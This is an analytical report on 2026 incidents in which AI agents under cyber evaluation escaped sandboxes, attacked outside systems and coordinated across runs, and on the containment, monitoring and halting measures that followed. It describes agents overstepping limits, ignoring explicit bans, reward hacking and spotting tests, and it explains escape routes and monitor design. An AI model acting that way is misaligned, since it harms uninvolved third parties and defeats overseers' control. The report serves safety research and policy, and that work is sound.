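Comparing AI tests with tests of bombs and bacteria works well for human errors, because people can dismiss a warning or trust a weak check in any kind of test. The comparison is less reliable for the thing being tested.

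#### An agent searches for gaps

Unlike fallout carried by wind or a virus carried by insects, an AI agent can search for a way out, trying one route after another and learning from each attempt. Suppose a sandbox has 10,000 possible exits and one is open by mistake. One random try has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it, but an agent that works through the exits in order will find it if it has enough time. A designer therefore can't treat a small or obscure gap as a small risk.

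In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion, called it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents will be "much more capable in six months". Her argument is strong for a sandbox that keeps an outside connection and relies on agents not finding a flaw, but weaker for one with no connection to other systems. It also does not describe every incident. AISI's agents attacked outsiders but did not try to break out of their virtual machines, since they already had internet access.

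Cotra's warning applies to agents with the same motivations as those at OpenAI. Developers may be able to change these motivations through training, while bomb designers have no comparable option. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. In AISI's simulated scenarios, Anthropic's later models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer. A model's tendency to attack is hard to use in a bound because it can vary greatly between tests.

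#### Software tests can be stopped and repeated

Nobody can recall a bomb's fallout, but an evaluator can end a run, as AISI did within an hour of its alert. This is a major advantage if somebody notices the problem in time. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, according to IST. At that average rate, they would take about 160 more during a one-hour delay. Ending a run also does not remove what the agent left elsewhere, such as accounts and stolen credentials that later agents can use.

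Researchers can also repeat a run with one thing changed, as Anthropic did when it altered the evidence shown to Mythos 5. Historians still disagree about how much Castle Bravo's extra yield contributed to the contamination of Rongelap, and nobody can repeat the test at 6 megatons to find out. Replays have limits too, because researchers have to simulate the outside world and may no longer have the original model.

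#### Distance gives little protection on a network

Fallout thins out and decays as it travels, so Nevada's wide evacuation area could still protect people if the predicted size of a release was badly wrong. The harm from a network attack doesn't fall with distance in this way. A well-defended server next door may be safer than a poorly defended one on another continent, and an evaluator can't know the state of every system an agent might find. Mythos 5 published its malicious package before it had any information about the security company whose database it later entered.

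Nevada's nuclear test teams could move people indoors and replace contaminated milk because they knew who lived downwind. An AI developer usually learns who needs help only after the agent has reached them, and stolen data does not become harmless with time as fallout does. But the developer can disconnect the test from the network beforehand, which closes every network route at once and is a more complete barrier than Nevada's engineers ever had.

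## Sandboxing: setting and checking the boundary of an evaluation

Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all made it harder for agents in hacking tests to reach the internet. They have also changed how they check their sandboxes, what they tell the agents and how they stop a run that goes wrong.

In August 2025, AISI published sandboxing guidelines for staff on choosing isolation to match the risk of each evaluation. It expected a technical lead and a senior manager to make these choices case by case. Its main worry then was that agents would accidentally damage infrastructure. In June 2026, AISI repeated the advice to match containment to risk in a public engineering playbook. A month later, its agents attacked outsiders because staff were relying on a risk judgement they had made for weaker models.

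AISI has now reversed the default, so agents stay offline unless staff justify giving them internet access.

The table matches the main new measures to the assumptions that failed in 2026.

| Assumption that failed | New measure | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agents were offline | Check the isolation before every evaluation | Announced, without test results |
| The package service was a safe exception | Close indirect routes and add a second network barrier | Announced, without test results |
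| Repairing known flaws would keep agents in | Have models try to escape, and repeat the test | Such tests have found real gaps |
| Agents would leave outsiders alone | Withhold internet access and spell out the limits | Instructions made attacks rarer in replays |
| The tasks could be solved | Confirm that each task has a solution | Indirect, from a training experiment |
| Somebody would notice in time | Monitor runs live and stop them | Worked on known incidents |

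Some of these measures are further along than others. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, though work remained. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices, which it says it also follows. OpenAI says it has made many of its changes but is still developing others, including a tool for halting whole classes of evaluation at once. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reported that Irregular, the testing company, had fixed the problems on its side but gave few details.

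AISI hopes to turn such measures into shared best practice that could later inform formal standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

### Closing the indirect routes

In July, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared service that had one. Under its new rules, OpenAI denies high-risk runs both direct and indirect internet access, except through a controlled service that supplies cached web content to tasks that need it.

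Evaluators can easily overlook indirect routes out of a sandbox. Some AI companies offer a web search tool that runs on their own servers, so a model can use the web even from a sealed sandbox. *Isolation Levels*, METR's guide to the software it runs its tests on, warns that a sandbox's network rules do not apply to such tools and tells staff to treat switching one on as granting network access.

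OpenAI now assumes that agents may take over any single machine or service, and it is putting two separate network barriers around high-risk runs, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. In July, an agent took over the virtual machine hosting its sandbox. One barrier stopped it there, but the agent then got around that barrier through Artifactory, the package service.

A shared exception can cancel most of the benefit of a second barrier. Suppose each of two barriers has a one in 100 chance of containing a gap that an agent can use. If the gaps are independent, both barriers will have one in only one case in 10,000. But suppose there is also a one in 200 chance that staff have let the same unsafe service through both. The chance of an escape route is then

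0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051,

or about one in 200. Strengthening either barrier would hardly change this figure, whereas removing the service would cut it about fiftyfold.

Virtual machines, which imitate a separate computer, used to count as strong isolation, and AISI's 2025 toolkit offered them for high-risk tests. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorsed a warning from the security company Trail of Bits that an ordinary virtual machine can no longer contain an agent skilled at hacking. The company had tested this with GPT-5.6-Cyber and concluded that such machines have too many features an agent could attack, including harmless-looking ones such as a display. Anthropic has moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and is asking unreleased models to look for weaknesses in it.

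None of this helps if staff forget to switch the isolation on, as happened at Irregular. METR's software has a stricter setting that stops an evaluation from starting if any required control is missing. A failed start is a nuisance, but it lets staff find the error before an agent can use it. Staff still have to choose this setting unless the people who run the system make it the default.

### Checking the boundary from outside

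Trying to get out of a sandbox, while watching from a machine outside it for anything that escapes, is a more reliable check than reading its settings. The settings show what somebody intended, but not whether they are in force or whether an approved service gives access to other systems.

It can be hard to tell from inside a sandbox whether an action affects a real system. METR notes that one kind of protective software imitates parts of a computer that look dangerously open, but nothing an agent does to them reaches the host machine. METR therefore advises judging an escape test by whether the agent reached the host. Conversely, Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation.

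Anthropic wants its partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the evaluation begins. The model first examines its configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This test is itself dangerous, and it relies on the model to obey the instruction to stop. Anthropic therefore asks for close human supervision and no internet access, ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

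AISI used a double sandbox of this kind for a set of 18 escape tasks it published in March 2026. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that leading models often escaped from sandboxes that had common set-up mistakes. One model found an exit the designers had not known about, which is good evidence that such tests can expose real gaps.

The same results show how quickly reassuring findings can become outdated. Every successful escape in AISI's tests used a publicly known flaw, and no model solved the hardest tasks, which AISI thought would take an experienced professional one or two hours. About four months later, OpenAI's agents were finding previously unknown flaws in Artifactory.

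A failed escape attempt is also weak evidence when the evaluation will be much larger than the check. If a model fails to escape in 300 independent attempts, the 3/*n* rule puts the upper limit on its success rate at 1%, so an evaluation of 5,000 runs could still produce about 50 escapes. Anthropic recommends testing at length for this reason, because some evaluations involve thousands of runs. Success rates in AISI's tests also rose when models had more computing power to reason with, so a check should give the model at least as much as the evaluation will.

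Staff need to repeat the check whenever something changes, including the model. A new model can make an old barrier inadequate even if the settings stay the same. Staff also need to check again after repairs. When OpenAI resumed its evaluations after a repair, its agents got back online within hours. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test its research systems regularly, and Anthropic wants partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

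Anthropic's records suggest that set-up mistakes are common even at a company that pays attention to them. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations for escapes. It found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to an intrusion outside the sandbox.

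### What to tell the agents

In its prompts, Irregular told agents that they had no internet access. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead, an instruction that still applies if the network settings are wrong and the agent can get online.

Anthropic also wants every prompt to state the permitted targets and actions and the limits of the network. That statement can itself be wrong. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company typically checks that a fictional target doesn't share its name with a real business or website, but in this case the name matched a real domain. A prompt that authorised an attack on the target by name would have directed the agent to the real company as well.

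Clear limits helped make attacks much rarer in OpenAI's and AISI's experiments, but Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after an explicit ban. Instructions can reduce how many agents test a barrier, but the barrier still has to stop those that do. AISI now says that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". *Securing AI testing environments*, published by the Australian government in November 2026, also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

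#### Tasks that can be solved

Checking that tasks have solutions also gives agents less reason to try to get past the barrier, because they have a legitimate way to pass. Anthropic now requires partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding checks that agents can solve its tasks by the intended route.

Broken tasks can also do harm during training. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems that included broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Its researchers then deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat on. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much.

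The experiment supports the link between rewarded cheating and later attacks, though it tested an extreme case. It also suggests that fixing the tasks in an evaluation won't be enough if the model learned bad habits from tasks in training.

It is hard to check whether some of the most informative tests can be solved. Zero Energy, a simulated network that AISI described in December 2026, has no planted way in, because its designers wanted to know whether models could find their own. Staff therefore cannot verify such a test by following an intended solution. They have to expect that some agents will run out of legitimate options, and make the sandbox strong enough to contain them.

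### Stopping a run

METR's guide warns that "isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." An agent with access to one approved website can still misuse that website. For high-risk runs, METR recommends that a person review the agent's actions live and be able to end the run.

Anthropic has automated this step in its internal evaluations. When its monitor detects an aggressive attempt to escape or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks outside partners to monitor continuously, and wants them to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. Without that information, a monitor would have difficulty telling an attack on the mock target from an attack on a system outside the exercise.

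OpenAI relies more on staff. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behaviour. For severe alerts, it expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

Blocking suspicious behaviour before investigating it will interrupt some legitimate tests, since hacking exercises involve so much of it. Past experience suggests that these interruptions are worth accepting. OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert, and Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

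Published tests of monitoring are encouraging but mostly retrospective. OpenAI found that the reviewing system in its public coding agent would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run it checked. But OpenAI already knew what it was looking for, as did Anthropic when it tested its blocking monitors.

The shutdown also needs testing. The Australian guidance advises organisations to rehearse emergency shutdowns and to issue short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. Otherwise they may discover during an incident that the shutdown doesn't reach every machine, or that an agent's stolen login still works after its run has ended.

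### Realism against isolation

After the incidents, Irregular argued that tests sometimes need internet access because real attackers use it, and without it "threat scenarios lose fidelity". If a closed test makes a model look weaker than it is, its developer may release it with inadequate safeguards, which could harm the public far more than a test with internet access would have. Wardang's scientists faced the same conflict between quarantine and realism.

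The case against open access is that the people at risk have not agreed to take part and usually don't know about the test. A developer also can't undo the theft of a stranger's data, whereas it can allow for a score that may be too low by assuming that the model is more capable than it appeared.

#### Full isolation

Cutting every connection gives the firmest bound, but agents lose tools and information, and may also realise that they are being tested.

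AISI demonstrated the second problem with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Staff put the agent in a sandbox with external network access initially blocked and asked it to find out where it was. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent identified the institute, worked out an employee's full name, reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research and reasoned that it was inside an evaluation. As AISI hardened the sandbox, the agent kept finding new ways to recover the information. Removing every clue might not help, since an empty environment is also a sign of a test.

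An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide its abilities, and an open connection doesn't reliably prevent it from recognising the test. AISI accepted the risk to outsiders when it tested Mythos 5 with an open connection, but the agent still didn't believe its surroundings were real.

#### Limited access

A compromise is to allow only the connections a task needs. OpenAI's cached service works this way, and METR lets staff name the individual sites an agent may reach. Anthropic will consider internet access for tests of its unreleased models only after working with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that go out of scope.

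Limited access worked badly at OpenAI, where Artifactory was such an exception. The safest option is to have no live connection. AISI gave its agents internet access mainly so that they could download tools, but staff could instead copy many common tools and manuals into the sandbox beforehand. They would miss some, because it is hard to predict what an agent will need, but if an agent fails for lack of a tool, staff can add it and run the test again.

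Developers shouldn't approve a site just because it is well known. Programmers routinely get software from both the public registry where Mythos 5 published malware and the code-sharing site where it harassed a maintainer. Letting agents read from such a site is much less dangerous than letting them post to it, though even a read request can carry information out of the sandbox.

#### Realistic replicas

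Evaluators can also build a convincing target inside the sandbox. AISI has been making its simulated networks harder since April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

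Evaluators can therefore use a replica to reveal advanced skills and separate stronger models from weaker ones. But these results compare models with one another, so they don't measure how much internet access would raise a score. If a model solves a network every time, the result gives only a minimum for its ability, and evaluators have to build a harder network.

Replicas are least convincing where an attack depends on other people. A simulated company can have realistic servers, but testing whether a model can deceive a software maintainer requires someone to play the maintainer. Paid volunteers could do this inside a closed network. That would cost more than leaving the internet open, but the people the model tried to deceive would have agreed to take part.

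For ordinary tests of hacking skill, the argument for a live connection looks weak, since a replica stocked with tools can supply much of what an attacker gets from the internet. Irregular's public case for access rests on reasoning about how attackers work and does not include measured scores. Evaluators could measure how much the missing information matters by testing the same model on the same replica twice, once with a large stored collection of web pages and tools and once without. Neither run would require the agents to contact outsiders. If the scores barely differed, that would undercut the main reason for a live connection.

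## Staging: the order of tests and the decision to continue or stop

A sandbox can pass every check and still have a gap, so evaluators have good reason to put a weak agent inside before a strong one. They can also begin with harmless tasks, start with a few runs instead of thousands, and leave a model's safeguards on until the rest of the test has worked. After each stage, somebody has to decide whether to go on.

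### Starting small

Keeping the safeguards on at first has little downside. If Irregular had begun its exercises with a released model and its hacking filters, staff could have found the open internet connection while the filters were in place to block an attack. But a stage like this tests the set-up more than the model. OpenAI's experiments suggest that its models attack outside systems far less often when they run with the instructions and software of its public products, so good behaviour with safeguards is weak evidence about behaviour without them.

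Starting with a few runs offers less protection than one might expect. After *n* clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If the next stage is *k* times as large, the expected number of failures in it could be as high as

*kn* × 3/*n* = 3*k*.

An evaluator who goes from 100 clean runs to 1,000 might therefore see about 30 escapes, as might one who goes from 1,000 to 10,000. Doubling the number of runs at each stage lowers that number to 6 but takes more stages. Either way, somebody has to watch the larger stage and stop it at the first failure.

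A small test stage can also miss effects that appear only when many agents share a service. According to OpenAI, the first file that one of its agents is known to have left in Artifactory, the package service, dates from 20 April 2026. The first message to other agents followed three weeks later. A trial of a few dozen runs would probably have missed both.

### Safety rules before release

Developers wrote most of their safety rules with release in mind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against severe harm before release once a model reaches the High capability level, but requires them during development only at a higher level, Critical. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release and that testing them just before release is not enough. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

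On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It began to monitor all internal use of Astra with tools and kept many Astra workloads paused until they could meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing its model over cyber risk. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so waiting for a model to reach the Critical level would have been too late to prevent that attack.

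Rules that tighten at a threshold may also leave the first tests of a new model under the weaker rules, because a developer has to test the model to learn whether it has crossed the threshold. OpenAI partly avoided this with Astra by acting on preliminary evidence. A more cautious developer could give every new model the protection required for the level above its predecessor's.

OpenAI has since stopped tying some requirements to the Critical level. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the compute used by the monitored activity. It also plans to extend its framework to cover training as well as release.

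Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over it. Axios reported that Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could leave less careful ones ahead. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. The argument against pausing alone applies to training and releasing models. It is a much weaker reason to continue an individual hacking test, because a developer can stop one for a few days without falling far behind.

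### Harmless stand-ins in biology

In hacking tests, the agent carries out the dangerous act on a mock target. Biology evaluators can't let a volunteer make a dangerous virus, so they substitute a harmless task that requires similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind.

The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without safety filters. The volunteers worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Staff gave them safety training but did not teach them the techniques. The main measure was how many completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing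 a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks in the trial. Its advantage was clearest at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, but even that difference could be due to chance. Volunteers with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before failing.

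So few people finished that the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The result is consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the likely benefit at about 1.4 times, with a range that also included no benefit.

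The trial is better evidence about how hard the work was. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish.

#### From the harmless task to the harmful one

Using a harmless virus made the trial's own hazard zone easy to bound, since even complete success would not have produced anything dangerous. Publication was the main remaining pathway to harm. A board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts reviewed that risk and authorised the paper. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each had a seat on the board but no authority over the design.

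A stand-in supports different conclusions depending on whether it is easier or harder than the real task. This one was easier because the volunteers did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. Beginners who fail the easier version would probably also fail the harder one with the same help. If many had succeeded, it would have been much less clear whether they could manage the steps the trial left out.

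That reasoning holds only for similar people using similar models. The volunteers had four hours of training in using AI, and people with more practice might get more out of it. Newer models and automated laboratory tools could also help more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Whether earlier stages predict later ones

The models in the biology trial were less useful than written tests had suggested. They had outperformed experts on questions about laboratory work, but both groups of volunteers rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In hacking, early tests have more often made later models look safer than they were, as when AISI relied on its experience with weaker models.

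The case for relying on trends is that ability may grow steadily even when results seem to jump. If an attack has 20 steps and a model has the same independent chance *q* of succeeding at each, its chance of completing the attack is *q*²⁰.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An evaluator who counts only completed attacks would see almost none and then a rapid rise. Scoring each step separately would give much earlier warning.

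Models can still improve fast enough to make a test out of date. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described that model, announced in April 2026, as "a step up" in a field that was already advancing rapidly. About a month later, a newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated network that no model had completed before, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Chance can exaggerate such a jump, since a model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. But a developer who had chosen a barrier to suit the April version would have needed to recheck it in May, even though the model's name had not changed.

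Tests could also miss a sudden jump altogether, because scoring each step gives early warning only if evaluators know what the steps are. In OpenAI's hacking test, for example, nobody had listed "join several hundred other agents" as a step.

Developers can also get warning from trends in behaviour if they measure them as they happen. When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the Hugging Face attack, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the research model's training runs. Anthropic caught a different problem during training. In February 2026 it noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty. It discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. Anthropic's later pre-release checks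 still failed to reveal how recklessly Mythos 5 could behave.

### Stopping a test and starting again

The three organisations stopped their tests for different reasons in July 2026, and they required different things before restarting.

| Halt | What prompted it | What stopped | What came before the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 5 July | The package service had crashed | Cyber evaluations | Repairs to the known flaws |
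| OpenAI, 19 July | A security alert | The hacking test, then most work in which frontier models could run code or go online | A review of each workload, with stronger isolation and monitoring |
| Anthropic, 23 July | Transcripts that suggested internet access | All cyber evaluations | A blocking monitor, a search of recent transcripts and stronger sandboxes |
| AISI, 28 July | Data leaving through Tor | Related evaluations and staff access to the most capable models | No condition announced in its August report |

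Anthropic stopped testing when it suspected a problem, a day before it identified the first three incidents. OpenAI was slower to stop on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. Between those times, agents read the company's stored secrets and took control of a machine that hosted part of its network.

OpenAI's new rule requires staff to pause a run if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a severe alert. In June, this would have required a halt about two hours before the agents read the secrets, assuming staff had classed an alert about unusual account activity as severe. Staff let that run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The rule's main benefit is that they now need a reason to continue after a severe alert.

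Any sign that the bound is wrong is a good reason to halt testing, even if no one has been harmed. Such signs include unexpected internet access and contact between runs that should be separate. OpenAI's staff saw both in late May. The company is now writing a list of behaviours that staff must report to more senior people, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

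Stopping a run should require less authority than restarting it. An unnecessary halt wastes time and money, but a mistaken restart can put agents back on the internet. OpenAI lets the staff who receive its most severe alerts end an experiment on their own authority, and says it will specify who may approve a restart. Ideally, whoever approves a restart would not be waiting for the test's results. Reviewers of nuclear tests in Nevada had to ignore a test's purpose and schedule for much the same reason.

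Before a restart, staff should be able to explain how the agents got out and show that the same model can't easily find another way. They also need to look for earlier warnings. OpenAI did not meet this standard on 7 July, and staff at Wardang resumed their rabbit trial without finding out how the virus had leaked.

By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed its own cyber evaluations and those of its partners. It was still investigating why its models had behaved as they did and correcting configuration errors in its sandboxes. Restarting without a full explanation of the behaviour is defensible if the sandbox will contain the agent whatever it tries. Unresolved configuration errors make it harder to claim that it will, although none of those Anthropic found had led to an intrusion outside the sandbox. Anthropic was more cautious about training and kept some high-risk tasks paused until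 a person could review them.

OpenAI was also more careful in its second restart than in its first. It decided separately for each workload whether that work could safely resume, and moved safety and alignment work to the new environments before other research.

### Outside investigations

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), the head of a policy organisation and a professor of AI governance, argued in August that the public knew of the incidents only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. However, Hugging Face had announced its break-in before OpenAI accepted responsibility, and outside researchers later found the agents' posts on the German wiki. Still, neither discovery depended on an institution responsible for looking for such incidents.

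On 28 July, METR called for companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and for independent researchers to lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. Its study of four developers, published in May, had documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish what the agents did, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, how the behaviour originated in training, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

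A full investigation would require investigators to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects this to take weeks or months. Its researchers had much less time and access at OpenAI. Anthropic has agreed to much broader terms, under which METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and employees may share confidential information with it.

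Both investigations depend on the company's consent. Fortune (2026) called for a regulator that could compel developers to hand over evidence, and cited Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Whitford (2026) wrote in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* that the United States has no settled approach to incidents during testing that are serious but don't threaten imminent catastrophe. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, with answers due by 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on 30 September.

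### Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal tests

The European Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring, after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the summer's incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If that exemption covers them, the law offers the least supervision when developers test unreleased models with safeguards off. Developers' own frameworks would then be the main limit on such tests in Europe.

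There are arguments that the Act does apply. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although that limit seems to be meant for planned trials and may not cover an agent that escapes by accident. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks from development as well as use. Finally, the exemption is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, than to the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

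The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026. The incidents under inquiry happened between those dates.

*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Office could open formal cases in December, though the decision may slip into January. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still considering the companies' answers.
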